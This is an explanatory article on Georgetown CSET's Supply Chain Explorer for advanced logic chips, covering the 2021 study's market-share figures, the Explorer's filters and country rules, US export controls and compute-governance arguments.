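# The ETO Supply Chain Explorer: CSET's map of how advanced chips are made and who supplies them

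## Background: how chips are made, and the 2021 study behind the map

The Supply Chain Explorer is a free interactive website that maps how companies produce advanced logic chips and which countries and firms supply the tools and materials. Logic chips, unlike memory chips, perform computations, and those that train and run AI systems are made with the newest manufacturing methods. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), released the Explorer in October 2022. Arnold, VerWey and colleagues (2022) write in *ETO Supply Chain Explorer* that it is meant to orient non-experts quickly. ETO's launch post, *A guide for the perplexed*, describes these non-experts as the policymakers, business leaders, researchers and investors who must make decisions about chips without a doctorate in semiconductor engineering.

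CSET's April 2020 report *AI Chips* explains why people who work on AI policy would want such a map. General-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for government control, so the focus is on hardware. Running the same AI work on older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more than running it on the best chips, whose supply chains run through the United States and a small number of allied democracies. A government that controls a necessary link in those chains can make advanced AI slower and more expensive for a rival to build, but it first has to know where the links are.

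### From design to finished chip

The CSET study *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) supplied many of the Explorer's first figures. It divides chip production into three steps: design, fabrication, and a last step of assembly, testing and packaging.

Engineers start designing a chip by specifying what it has to do in the phone, car or server that will contain it. They then draw a schematic of connected electrical components, turn it into a physical layout of components and wires, and check that a chip built to that layout will behave as intended. Until the 1970s, engineers drew their designs by hand. A modern chip has billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, so designers rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay them out. They also license core IP, reusable blocks of finished design, from firms such as Britain's Arm, and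 build their own work around it.

Fabrication turns the layout into a physical chip. A furnace forms a cylinder of silicon, which wafer makers slice into thin discs called wafers. In a factory called a fab, machines form transistors in the silicon, then add metal wiring in insulating layers above it. A chip may contain dozens of layers.

To make one layer of a chip, a deposition tool first adds a thin film of material across the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then passes light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the photoresist dissolves where the light has struck it. Etching tools carve the resulting pattern into the film, and cleaning removes the remaining photoresist and the etched material. Sometimes the fab embeds atoms in the layer instead of etching it, a process called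 ion implantation, which changes how well that part of the silicon conducts. Finally, a polishing machine flattens the surface, a step called chemical mechanical planarization, and the cycle begins again with the next film. Inspection machines, called process control tools, check the wafer for errors throughout.

Lithography largely determines how fine the pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. The industry calls each generation of chips a "node" and labels it in nanometres. Each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as the one before. Khan and colleagues write that the best DUV machines, called argon fluoride (ArF) immersion scanners, can serve nodes down to 7 nm, while mass production at 5 nm needs EUV. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV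 machines. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says a single EUV machine can cost nearly $400 million. Tools of all kinds make up 70–80% of the $10–20 billion that a new fab costs.

A finished wafer holds dozens of chips in a grid. In the last step, machines cut the chips apart, mount each one on a frame with wires that connect it to external devices, seal it in a protective casing and test it. This work takes a lot of labour and is the easiest part of the business to enter, so firms historically located it in developing countries.

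Some companies, such as Intel, do all three steps themselves. Others, such as Nvidia, design and sell their chips but pay a foundry, a fab that manufactures for other firms, to make them. A single chip often goes through more than 1,000 steps and crosses borders at least 70 times before it reaches a customer.

### CSET's search for chokepoints

According to Georgetown University's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the university established CSET in January 2019, within its school of foreign service, to study the security effects of new technology and supply nonpartisan analysis to policymakers. Chips were an early subject. CSET's *Supply Chains* describes the aim of this research as helping the United States keep secure access to such technologies and helping it and its allies "preserve a generational lead over peer competitors". ETO's launch post calls the same research impartial.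 Its figures can be impartial, but the choice of what to study favored the United States and its allies from the start.

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), Saif Khan, then a research fellow at CSET, named lithography machines as the main "choke-point" in China's supply of AI chips, ahead of deposition, etching and process control tools. He noted that three countries held more than 90% of the market for chipmaking tools, and that only Dutch and Japanese firms sold the lithography machines essential for chips at 45 nm and below. Without those machines and the most advanced American and Japanese tools, he expected Chinese fabs to eventually fall back to the 90 nm node at best, while leading AI chips typically needed 16 nm or smaller. He also warned that a joint ban would reduce the leading toolmakers' revenue from China, which was between 15% and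 30% of their total, at least in the short run. Toolmakers might also move operations to countries without controls, and China might retaliate.

CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* argued that the order of controls also mattered. If governments restricted AI chips before the tools for making them, the targeted country would probably invest in its own fabs, and the allied advantage would erode. American rules did not yet follow this advice. As CSET reported in October 2020, they covered some lithography, deposition and ion implantation tools, but not etching and process control tools, EDA software or the graphics processors most used to train AI. Officials had historically approved most applications for licences to sell controlled items.

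### The 2021 study

Lithography was the obvious case. To find the others, Khan and colleagues went through the whole chain piece by piece, and they published the result in January 2021. They wanted to show policymakers which parts of the chain a government could target with controls, and which parts limited its options. They warned that a policy affecting a single firm can have global consequences worth tens of billions of dollars. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the Explorer's data drew on this study until the July 2025 update.

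The study covers seven sectors. Research and development supports all the others. Production consists of the three steps from design to packaging, and four sectors supply its inputs: chipmaking tools, materials, EDA software and core IP. The last sector is end use, in which the chips go into products. Most of the figures are for 2019, but the market shares for assembly, testing and packaging are for 2018.

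Country shares are based on where firms are headquartered, regardless of where their factories are. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not fully capture national strength, since many US firms keep large operations in China and elsewhere. US firms held 33% of the fabrication market, yet only about 10% of the world's fab capacity was in the United States, according to the companion brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021). Location explains only part of that gap, because market share and share of capacity are not quite the same thing. A change of ownership can also shift a country's share even if no operations move. When the study appeared, Nvidia had offered to buy Arm, which would have raised the US share of core IP from 52% to more than 90%.

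The study's central table gives each segment's share of the value that the whole chain adds, and then divides the segment among countries and regions:

| Segment | Value added | US | China | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | Europe | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | 1.5% | 96% | <1% | 3% | <1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Core IP | 0.9% | 52% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 43% | 2% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 4% | 56% | 10% | 16% | 14% | 0% |
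| Fabrication tools | 14.9% | 44% | 1% | 29% | 2% | <1% | 23% | 1% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging tools | 2.4% | 23% | 9% | 44% | 9% | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 6% | 10% | 3% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 7% | 10% | 22% | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 14% | 7% | 13% | 29% | 5% | 4% |
| **Total** | 100% | 39% | 6% | 14% | 16% | 12% | 11% | 2% |

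The weights in the "value added" column come from industry revenues. Khan and colleagues divide the 2019 semiconductor market of $444.5 billion among design, fabrication and packaging, then subtract what firms in each step spend on inputs to avoid double counting. Fabrication, for example, accounts for $248.1 billion. Of that, $66.4 billion goes to toolmakers and $10.9 billion to wafer makers, and these amounts are the weights for tools and wafers. The remaining $170.8 billion, which includes other materials that Khan and colleagues could not split by country, is 38.4% of the market.

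A country's total is then a weighted average: multiply its share of each segment by the segment's weight, and add up the products. For the United States, in the order of the table:

1.5%×96% + 0.9%×52% + 2.5%×0% + 14.9%×44% + 2.4%×23% + 29.8%×47% + 38.4%×33% + 9.6%×28% ≈ 38.4%

The published figure is 39%; rounded inputs would explain the small difference. The same sum for China gives about 6.0%, which matches the table. About 5.5 percentage points of that come from design, fabrication and packaging.

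The country shares for design, fabrication and packaging are also the least certain. Companies like Intel, which do all three in-house, do not report separate revenues for each, so the shares are CSET's own estimates. Together, these segments account for 77.8% of the weight in the totals. The totals are accurate enough to show that the United States is far ahead of China, but a difference of a point or two between countries means little.

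### Why a small share can matter more than a large one

Reading the totals as a measure of power creates a bigger problem, because value added measures how much money a segment brings in, not whether buyers can go elsewhere. US firms hold 96% of the market for EDA software, but this adds only 1.4 percentage points to the American total because EDA is 1.5% of the value. Their 28% share of assembly, testing and packaging adds 2.7 points, nearly twice as much. Yet a Chinese firm that loses an American packaging supplier can turn to Taiwanese or Chinese ones, while only US firms sell the full range of software that engineers need to design a leading-edge chip.

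EUV machines are an even more extreme case. ASML sold $3.1 billion worth of them in 2019, equal to about 0.7% of the semiconductor market, but nobody could mass-produce chips at the 5 nm node without them.

China can have leverage too. It is strongest in raw materials, which have no row in the table and so aren't counted in the 6%. In 2019 China accounted for 95.7% of the world's primary production of low-grade gallium and 83.6% of the world's tungsten.

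Khan and colleagues therefore assessed leverage separately, using their own judgement to rate Chinese firms' capabilities in dozens of categories on a scale from internationally competitive to none. They define chokepoints as items that advanced chip production needs, that only the United States and its allies produce, and in which China's capabilities are low, minimal or absent. Their list includes EDA software, core IP, photoresists, the most advanced logic fabs, and many tools, with EUV and ArF immersion scanners at the top. It covers only China's weaknesses; a Chinese analyst's list would differ and would probably include the US need for gallium.

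According to a note in the 2021 study, a chokepoint is more robust if the item is tangible and hard to steal or copy, if it is expensive, if making it takes know-how that people carry in their heads, and if high entry costs keep the number of suppliers small. An EUV machine meets all of these criteria. EDA software fits them less well, since a program is not tangible. The American firms' relationship with chipmakers helps protect them. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, give the firms early access to the details of new manufacturing processes, which Chinese competitors may get late or incomplete.

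In the companion brief, Khan drew on the analysis to recommend that China be kept dependent on imports for advanced chips, so that the United States and its allies could withhold them from dangerous uses such as military AI and surveillance. He proposed that the producing countries jointly refuse, by default, to license sales of advanced chipmaking tools to Chinese fabs, starting with EUV and ArF immersion machines. The same rule would cover advanced photomasks and photoresists. As a fallback, he suggested limiting Chinese chip designers' access to EDA software and core IP. He supported continued chip exports to China for peaceful commercial use and advised against unilateral controls where buyers had other suppliers.

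He acknowledged that a broader ban on chipmaking tools would cost more. A ban on tools for 28 nm and below would affect a Chinese market that he projected at $7.5 billion in 2021. Starting at 16 nm would reduce that to $1.1 billion, but would leave China able to make better chips. Besides the controls, he recommended publicly funding research and new US fabs, reducing needless trade barriers, challenging China's subsidies, easing access to foreign talent and screening Chinese investment more closely.

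Khan later worked on chip policy in government. According to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, he moved from CSET to the White House National Security Council as Director for Technology and National Security. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in its biography of him that his work at the Council included semiconductor, AI and quantum policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which administers most US export controls on chips, lists him as Senior Advisor to the Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies. None of these institutions credits him with drafting the chip controls the United States announced in October 2022.

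## The October 2022 release: what the Explorer shows and how it counts

The 2021 study runs to more than 90 pages with its notes, and a reader who wants to know who makes photoresists has to find the right table. The Explorer puts the same kind of information on one page that anyone can scroll and click through. CSET's website credits the Explorer to Zachary Arnold, John VerWey, Jennifer Melot and Neha Singh and dates it 16 October 2022, but ETO's change log gives 19 October as the initial release.

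The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) launched at the same time as the Explorer and introduced two other tools alongside it. These were an updated Map of Science, which organises the world's research literature, and the Country Activity Tracker, which compares countries' AI research, patents and investment. The Musk Foundation and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy helped to pay for all three. Unlike the other two, the Explorer uses a dataset small enough for researchers to have compiled by hand. It is also the tool most clearly aimed at people who know nothing about its subject.

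### Reading the map

The Explorer shows chip production as a sequence of processes grouped into stages. Under each process, it lists the inputs: materials, which the process uses up, and tools, which it does not. In the fabrication stage, for example, it lists deposition tools and deposition materials under deposition, and lithography tools under photolithography.

Clicking any of these opens a detail pane with a description in plain English, the main supplier firms and countries, and market shares where ETO has them. Some inputs also have variants, which appear only in the pane or in a menu of specific inputs. Deposition tools, for instance, include chemical vapour deposition (CVD) tools, which grow a film from reacting gases and have variants of their own.

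The rest of the interface is a set of filters that highlight some parts of the map and fade out the others. According to the documentation for the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, the country filter adds up the market shares of the countries the user selects. It then colours each stage and input in one of six shades, with one for 0% and one for each 20-point band up to 81–100%. Where ETO has no figures, the filter shows a medium shade if one selected country is a supplier and a darker one if several are. A medium shade can therefore mean either a measured market share or only that a supplier exists, and the user has to open the detail pane to find out which.

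The company filter is cruder because it highlights everything a chosen firm supplies, however little. According to Ashley Lin's reading of the Explorer in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guest post on ETO's blog, Japan's Nikon has 9% of the market for ArF immersion scanners and ASML has the rest. The filter would therefore highlight these scanners equally for either company. In the 2022 release, the pane showed market shares only by country. ETO added company shares in July 2025.

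A third filter, for market concentration, highlights inputs that only a few countries supply. Users can apply only one filter at a time, so they cannot search the website for inputs that are both highly concentrated and supplied by, say, Dutch firms. ETO refers users to the raw data for questions like that.

### The first dataset

*Assembly, testing and packaging* (2023), from the global statistics website Our World in Data, reuses the Explorer's raw data and describes where it came from. Most of it is from the 2021 study. In 2022, ETO researchers expanded the company profiles with information they collected by hand from producers' websites and elsewhere online. They published the data on the code-sharing site GitHub under a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone copy and adapt it, even commercially, if they credit the source.

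*AI Semiconductor Project*, a set of interactive charts based partly on the 2025 version, lists five files: inputs, providers, provision, sequence and stages. Our World in Data took its country shares from the provision file, which links suppliers to what they supply. The Emerging Technology Observatory's post on the early version, *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain*, counted 274 companies across North America, Europe, and East and Southeast Asia.

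The first figures were mostly for 2019. That is the year of most of the study's market shares, and the date ETO gave for the old data when it announced the update in *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*. Our World in Data assigns the figures to 2021, and Lin describes them as "from around 2021", but it is the researchers' general understanding of the supply chain that dates from early 2021. Anyone who consulted the Explorer in its first weeks, when Washington had just announced new chip controls, was mostly looking at the market as it stood before the pandemic.

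### The concentration rule

ETO defines its concentration shades precisely. Call the market shares of the three largest supplier countries s₁, s₂ and s₃, in descending order. Then the shade is:

- darkest if s₁ > 75%, meaning that suppliers in a single country control more than three quarters of the market;
- medium if that is not so, but s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≥ 75%, meaning that suppliers in three or fewer countries control three quarters of it;
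- absent otherwise.

The darkest shade requires a share above 75%. Lin gives the US share of one kind of CVD tool as 75%, so the colour depends on the unrounded figure.

The rule is easiest to understand by applying it to the eight segments in the study by Khan and colleagues:

| Segment | Largest share | Three largest together | Shade under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | 96% (US) | 99% | Darkest |
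| Core IP | 52% (US) | 97% | Medium |
| Fabrication tools | 44% (US) | 96% | Medium |
| Wafers | 56% (Japan) | 86% | Medium |
| Assembly, testing and packaging tools | 44% (Japan) | 76% | Medium |
| Design | 47% (US) | 76% | Medium |
| Fabrication | 33% (US) | 74% | None |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 29% (Taiwan) | 71% | None |

The table treats Europe as one country, but splitting it up would not change any of the shades. The shades come from applying ETO's rule to the study's numbers, not from the website, where the colours may differ. The first dataset did not divide every segment as the study's table did. For example, Our World in Data's *Fabrication* (2023) lists Italy as a supplier alongside China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, while the study has only a column for Europe.

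Core IP gets its medium shade from just two countries, since the US share and the 43% that Lin attributes to the UK total 95%. Fabrication misses the medium shade by one point, with the United States at 33%, South Korea at 22% and Taiwan at 19%, for a total of 74%. Design exceeds the same threshold by one point. Both sets of shares are CSET's own estimates, and an error of two points in either total could change its colour, so the difference in shade means little.

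A bigger problem is that "fabrication" is too broad a category for the question most users have in mind. It combines the fabs that make AI processors with those that make memory chips, sensors and single transistors. Khan and colleagues found that three firms, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, controlled virtually all of the world's capacity for logic chips at 10 nm and below. They are based in three countries, so leading-edge fabrication would get at least the medium shade, while fabrication as a whole gets none. Fabrication tools are likewise shaded medium, even though one of them, the EUV machine, has a single Dutch supplier. An unshaded or lightly shaded category can therefore contain a severe chokepoint, and users have to check the narrowest variant available to find it.

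The rule also counts countries rather than firms. Japanese companies' 90% share of the photoresist market in the 2021 study would get the darkest shade, even though Khan and colleagues name five major Japanese producers. A fire at one of them would leave the other four in business, whereas a Japanese export ban would stop exports from all five. The filter is therefore better suited to studying what governments can do to each other than to studying accidents or bankruptcies.

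The shading also doesn't reflect how much an input matters. Lin notes that production of crystal-growing furnaces, which form the silicon cylinders for wafers, is highly concentrated. But the detail pane describes such equipment as having "relatively low value and complexity", which suggests that other countries could learn to make it. The market for these furnaces was worth $21 million in 2019, less than 1% of what ASML earned from EUV machines. A user who looked only at the filter's colours could mistake the furnaces and EUV machines for equally good targets.

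### Deciding which country a company belongs to

All of these shares depend on which country each company is assigned to. According to its documentation, ETO uses the headquarters of a company's "ultimate parent", the firm at the top of the chain of ownership. Khan and colleagues mentioned only firms' headquarters. The two rules give the same country for most companies, but not for Arm.

Arm, the leading vendor of core IP, is based in Britain and owned by the Japanese group SoftBank. Khan and colleagues note both facts, but in their table they attribute 43% of core IP to Europe and none to Japan. Lin, using the Explorer before July 2025, also lists the 43% under the UK. So the early version counted Arm as British, contrary to the rule that ETO now documents.

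Under a strict reading of that rule, the current version should count Arm as Japanese. SoftBank's web page *Arm* still lists the company as one of the group's business segments. ETO revised its country affiliations in July 2025 and may have reclassified Arm then, but its documentation does not name the company. On the old figures, the change would cut the UK's share of core IP from 43% to almost nothing and raise Japan's by the same amount. The concentration shade would stay medium, because the filter ignores which countries hold the shares.

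The new label is not obviously more useful than the old one. A policymaker who wanted to restrict Arm's licences to Chinese firms would probably still start with the British government. Arm China complicates the matter further, because Chinese investors owned 51% of the venture when the 2021 study appeared, and it brought in 27% of Arm's worldwide licensing revenue.

The same test affects EDA software less. Khan and colleagues counted Mentor Graphics as American, although the German company Siemens had owned it since 2017. They cite an estimate that gave Mentor 15.3% of the market. Reassigning that share to Germany would cut the US share from 96% to about 81%, a rough figure because the two numbers come from different sources. EDA would keep its darkest shade because the US share would still be above 75%, but the American position would look less like a monopoly.

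At least one company's assigned nationality appears to have changed between the study and Lin's post. Khan and colleagues gave China 97.6% of the small market for integrated assembly tools and named ASM Pacific as the Chinese supplier. Lin, using the Explorer, gives Singapore 98% of the same market. The two shares are so close that ETO had almost certainly reassigned ASM Pacific to Singapore. A user who compared the two sources without knowing this might conclude that China had lost the market to Singapore.

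Some companies have no clear nationality. *The chip landscape*, a 2025 OECD study of the world's fabs, gives STMicroelectronics as an example. The chipmaker is incorporated in the Netherlands and has its legal headquarters in Switzerland, with fabs in Singapore, France and Italy. Most commercial databases list it as Swiss or Italian. The company may be why Italy appears among the fabrication suppliers in ETO's first dataset, although the 2021 study labels it Swiss.

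### What the Explorer leaves out, and a different way to count

The Explorer gives a snapshot with no historical data, so it cannot show whether a country's share is rising or falling. It also does not include plant locations or firms' production capacity. ETO advises against using it to choose suppliers, manage logistics or vet vendors, and warns that it may be of little use to people who check regulatory compliance. A company that needs to know whether it may ship a particular machine to a particular Chinese fab needs the machine's specifications and the buyer's identity, which national market shares don't provide.

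The lack of locations matters most for questions about physical disruption, because an earthquake or a blockade can close the factories in a place, whoever owns them. The OECD has started to build a database for such questions that assigns each fab to the economy where it is located. It covers 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 are in production and the rest are planned or under construction.

The OECD measures each fab by the number of wafers it can process in a month. Because fabs use wafers of different sizes, it converts them all into 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch wafer has (12/8)² = 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so a fab that can process 100,000 12-inch wafers a month counts as 225,000 8-inch equivalents. This capacity measure does not account for how many of the chips work or what they sell for, so it is not directly comparable with the Explorer's market shares.

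By this measure, five economies (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States) had 87% of the world's capacity in September 2025. For logic chips below 20 nm, Taiwan led with 1.55 million wafers a month, followed by the United States with 0.84 million and China with 0.39 million. Domestic companies own most of the capacity in the five largest economies, so counting by location or by ownership gives broadly similar results there. The results differ in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Ireland, where foreign companies built most of the fabs, so a count by headquarters greatly understates these countries' importance to chip production.

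The gap may soon widen in the United States too, because TSMC and Samsung are among the five companies behind more than 90% of the planned growth in American capacity. The OECD will add their new fabs to the American total as they open, but under ETO's rule the output will still count as Taiwanese and South Korean.

The OECD's figures also have weaknesses. The OECD buys most of its data from the industry association SEMI and the research firm TechInsights, and SEMI lists only one chip generation per fab, often the most advanced. This tends to overstate capacity at the smallest nodes. Chinese chipmakers have little incentive to disclose what they can make, so the OECD thinks China's true total is probably higher than its estimate. For advanced Chinese fabs, the first problem makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, and nobody outside the companies can be sure which error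 is larger. "Below 20 nm" is another broad category, which includes 16 nm production lines as well as the lines below 6 nm that need EUV machines and make the best AI processors.

The database is less open than ETO's because the OECD's agreements with its data providers require it to publish totals by economy rather than figures for each fab. It is also much narrower, covering only fabrication, though the OECD may extend it to packaging and chipmaking tools. For now, neither source shows where the world's deposition or etching machines are built.

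## Finding chokepoints: use in export-control and compute-governance analysis

On 7 October 2022, the US government announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that issued them, describes two sets of controls. One requires licences to export advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and items for Chinese supercomputers. The other covers tools essential for making advanced chips, and other goods that a buyer would use to develop or produce such chips or tools. The rule also restricts how Americans may support this work in China.

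Arnold and colleagues date the Explorer to 16 October, nine days after the rule, so the published version cannot have been a source for it. Officials could have used the 2021 study instead, which had been out for 21 months.

The Bureau soon had to revise the rule. After it restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors, Nvidia cut the speed at which its chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Bureau restricted these chips in October 2023, partly by also considering a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (performance relative to the chip's area). A companion rule on chipmaking tools added more types of machine and extended the licence requirement to every country under a US arms embargo.

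Before revising the tool controls, the Bureau received 43 relevant public comments on the 2022 rule. Many commenters objected that the United States had acted alone. They argued that if foreign firms sold equivalent machines outside US control, Chinese buyers would switch to them, and other manufacturers would "design out" American parts to avoid the rules. Whether they were right depends on who else makes each machine, which the Explorer shows. American firms dominate some categories so heavily that the United States can act alone, at least for a while. In others it needs cooperation from Japan or the Netherlands, and it negotiated with both governments to align their controls on chipmaking tools.

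The wording of the controls also caused problems. The 2022 rule covered certain chemical vapour deposition tools that fill tiny gaps in a chip with cobalt or tungsten. One commenter pointed out that chipmakers had used tungsten deposition for more than two decades, on chips at 90 nm and above, so the rule would also cover machines for making older chips. The Bureau rewrote it to specify the tungsten capabilities it meant. An official can use the Explorer to identify deposition tools as a category, but needs an engineer to determine which ones matter.

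### Using the map

Two of the clearest documented uses of the Explorer come from people connected to it. One is *Through a Glass, Darkly* by John VerWey (2023), who helped create the Explorer. The paper starts from the problem that governments, companies and researchers have no shared way to judge where a new technology is heading. VerWey takes a framework from supply-chain security research and offers policymakers a template built on two ETO tools. Policymakers use the Map of Science to find technologies that show signs of emerging, then follow the Explorer's approach to map their supply chains.

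CSET's one-page summary, *Through a Glass Darkly*, calls the Explorer's method "technology agnostic", but the data cover only advanced chips. An analyst mapping quantum computers, for example, would have to identify the inputs and suppliers from scratch. That would probably be harder than it was for chips, because Khan and colleagues could draw on revenue figures from a large, established industry. An emerging technology may have few suppliers and no settled market in which to measure their shares.

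Our World in Data used the dataset more simply, republishing its country shares for general readers. Ashley Lin's guest post for ETO is closer to policy analysis. Lin uses the concentration filter to find chokepoints that get less attention than TSMC and EUV machines, then opens the detail panes to judge which of them matter.

She makes this judgement without a formula, by considering what the input does, how valuable and complex it is, and whether other countries already make it. Japan's 88% share of the wafer handler market, for example, probably doesn't give it a chokepoint, because the Explorer describes wafer handlers as relatively simple, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China make them too. If Japan stopped selling them, those firms could probably expand production.

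US firms hold 90% of the market for rapid thermal processing tools, which heat wafers quickly. Chipmakers need these tools at several points in fabrication. Lin considers them a particularly significant chokepoint among the deposition tools, although they rarely get news coverage.

Resist-processing tools, or "tracks", spread photoresist on wafers before lithography. Two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, hold 96% of the market. German, Chinese and South Korean firms make only less advanced models. Both DUV and EUV lithography require tracks, so a chipmaker with a Dutch EUV machine still depends on Japan.

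Lin is less certain about wafer bonders, which join wafers together. Austria's EV Group has 83% of the market and Germany's SUSS MicroTec has 13%. The tools did not feature prominently in early US controls, and she suggests only that policymakers look at them again.

Bonders also show how easily the country filter can mislead. Lin selected the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, the UK, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea to see how much of the chain America and its partners supply. Nearly everything turned dark blue, but bonders stayed pale because the selected countries supply only 18% of them. Adding Austria, which Lin had not selected, brings the total to about 100%.

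Her argument about EDA software is less convincing. She makes the familiar point that software is easier to transfer than machinery, and adds that the American lead hasn't stopped other countries from designing chips. But Chinese or European engineers may well be designing those chips with American software.

As the EUV figures showed, an input's market value can be a poor guide to its importance. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper on the supply chain behind AI, explains why with a standard result. Suppose a product costs C to make and uses a quantity x of some input at price p. The input's share of the cost is

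θ = px / C

and a 1% rise in p raises C by about θ × 1%. If gallium made up 0.1% of a product's cost, doubling its price would make the product only 0.1% more expensive. But a manufacturer that needs gallium and can't get any has to stop production.

Low prices can protect a dominant supplier. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material appeared, and China now makes about 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. It began requiring export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The seriousness of a chokepoint depends on how long it would take to build a replacement.

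### Why concentrated supply appeals to AI regulators

Export controls use concentrated supply to keep chips from a rival. Compute-governance researchers also want to use it for domestic regulation and international agreements. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes their case most fully.

They argue that developers of the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, so a government that can influence access to it can influence who builds such systems. The compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years.

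As CSET had argued in *AI Chips*, hardware is also easier to control than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy public data and algorithms, but a chip's owner can refuse to let others use it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking.

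These advantages would be worth much less if hundreds of companies made the chips. In fact, TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces, and Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. This helps a regulator in several ways:

- **Counting:** A few producers know how many chips they have made, so a government can ask them instead of searching the world's data centres.
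- **Tracking:** Producers can enter each chip in a registry before it leaves the factory, and later owners can report sales. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of this kind.
- **Withholding:** A refusal to sell has force because the buyer has nowhere else to go. New suppliers can't appear quickly either, since EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Knowing where the chips are does not reveal how their owners use them. Data-centre operators would have to report that, which raises privacy concerns, and most data centres run other work alongside AI. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls on compute could expose commercial secrets and concentrate power. The 19 authors differ widely on which, if any, of the policies they describe would be desirable.

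The paper makes the same claim about concentrated supply as the Explorer but does not use it. It cites neither the website nor the 2021 study. It does cite CSET's earlier report *AI Chips* and a 2023 brief on the chip supply chain by Akhil Thadani and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

### Can governments count on concentration?

Two papers from 2026 discuss what would happen if the supply chain became less concentrated. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the chain's concentration "a governance asset" that governments should actively preserve. He wants them to keep the option of halting dangerous AI development. In the regime he considers, states would ban training above a set amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and make sure that new chips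 went only to such centres.

That last task is manageable while a few fabs make virtually all high-end AI chips. If many countries had such fabs, inspectors would have more places to watch, and some governments might not let them in. Barnett therefore recommends export controls on chipmaking tools. At a minimum, he argues, governments should let the tools spread only to places likely to comply with future inspections. He cites Thadani and Allen for the current concentration of production, so his paper too shares the Explorer's premise but doesn't use its data.

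Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts that concentration is useful but warns against relying on it. He writes that a governance system that makes no allowance for concentration eroding "is building on a foundation it cannot control". His main concern is time. Some proposals need chips that can measure their own use and prove it to an inspector. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained them.

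Together that makes five and a half to eight years. If the work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would have been widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. The few firms that could build them into nearly every advanced chip would have to keep their position until then.

Nobody knows whether they will. Ansari cites some experts who place Chinese chipmaking generations behind in key areas and others who see rapid progress. CSET found that Chinese toolmakers were still gaining market share in 2025, though lithography remained one of their weakest areas. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's own innovation, so Barnett's remedy might shorten the window. Barnett's advice to preserve concentration is sensible for someone who wants the option of a halt, but governments can't preserve it simply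 by deciding to.

### Counting countries or counting firms

These arguments use "concentration" in more than one sense. A government that wants to deny chips to a rival needs the suppliers to be under its own jurisdiction or that of its allies. Counting chips is easier when there are few companies and few factories. The Explorer's concentration filter counts by country, while Akimitsu mostly counts by firm, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to assess mergers.

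The index is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal-sized firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. US authorities consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

| Market | Leading share | HHI by firm | Equivalent number of equal firms |
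|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 | 1.0 |

EDA software is the least concentrated market in this table, but it had the largest single-country share of any segment in the 2021 study. Applying the same formula to the study's country shares, 96% for the United States and 3% for Japan, gives 10,000 × (0.96² + 0.03²), or about 9,200. The data come from different years and sources, but that can't explain a gap this large. Most of the gap exists because the leading EDA firms compete with one another and are nearly all American.

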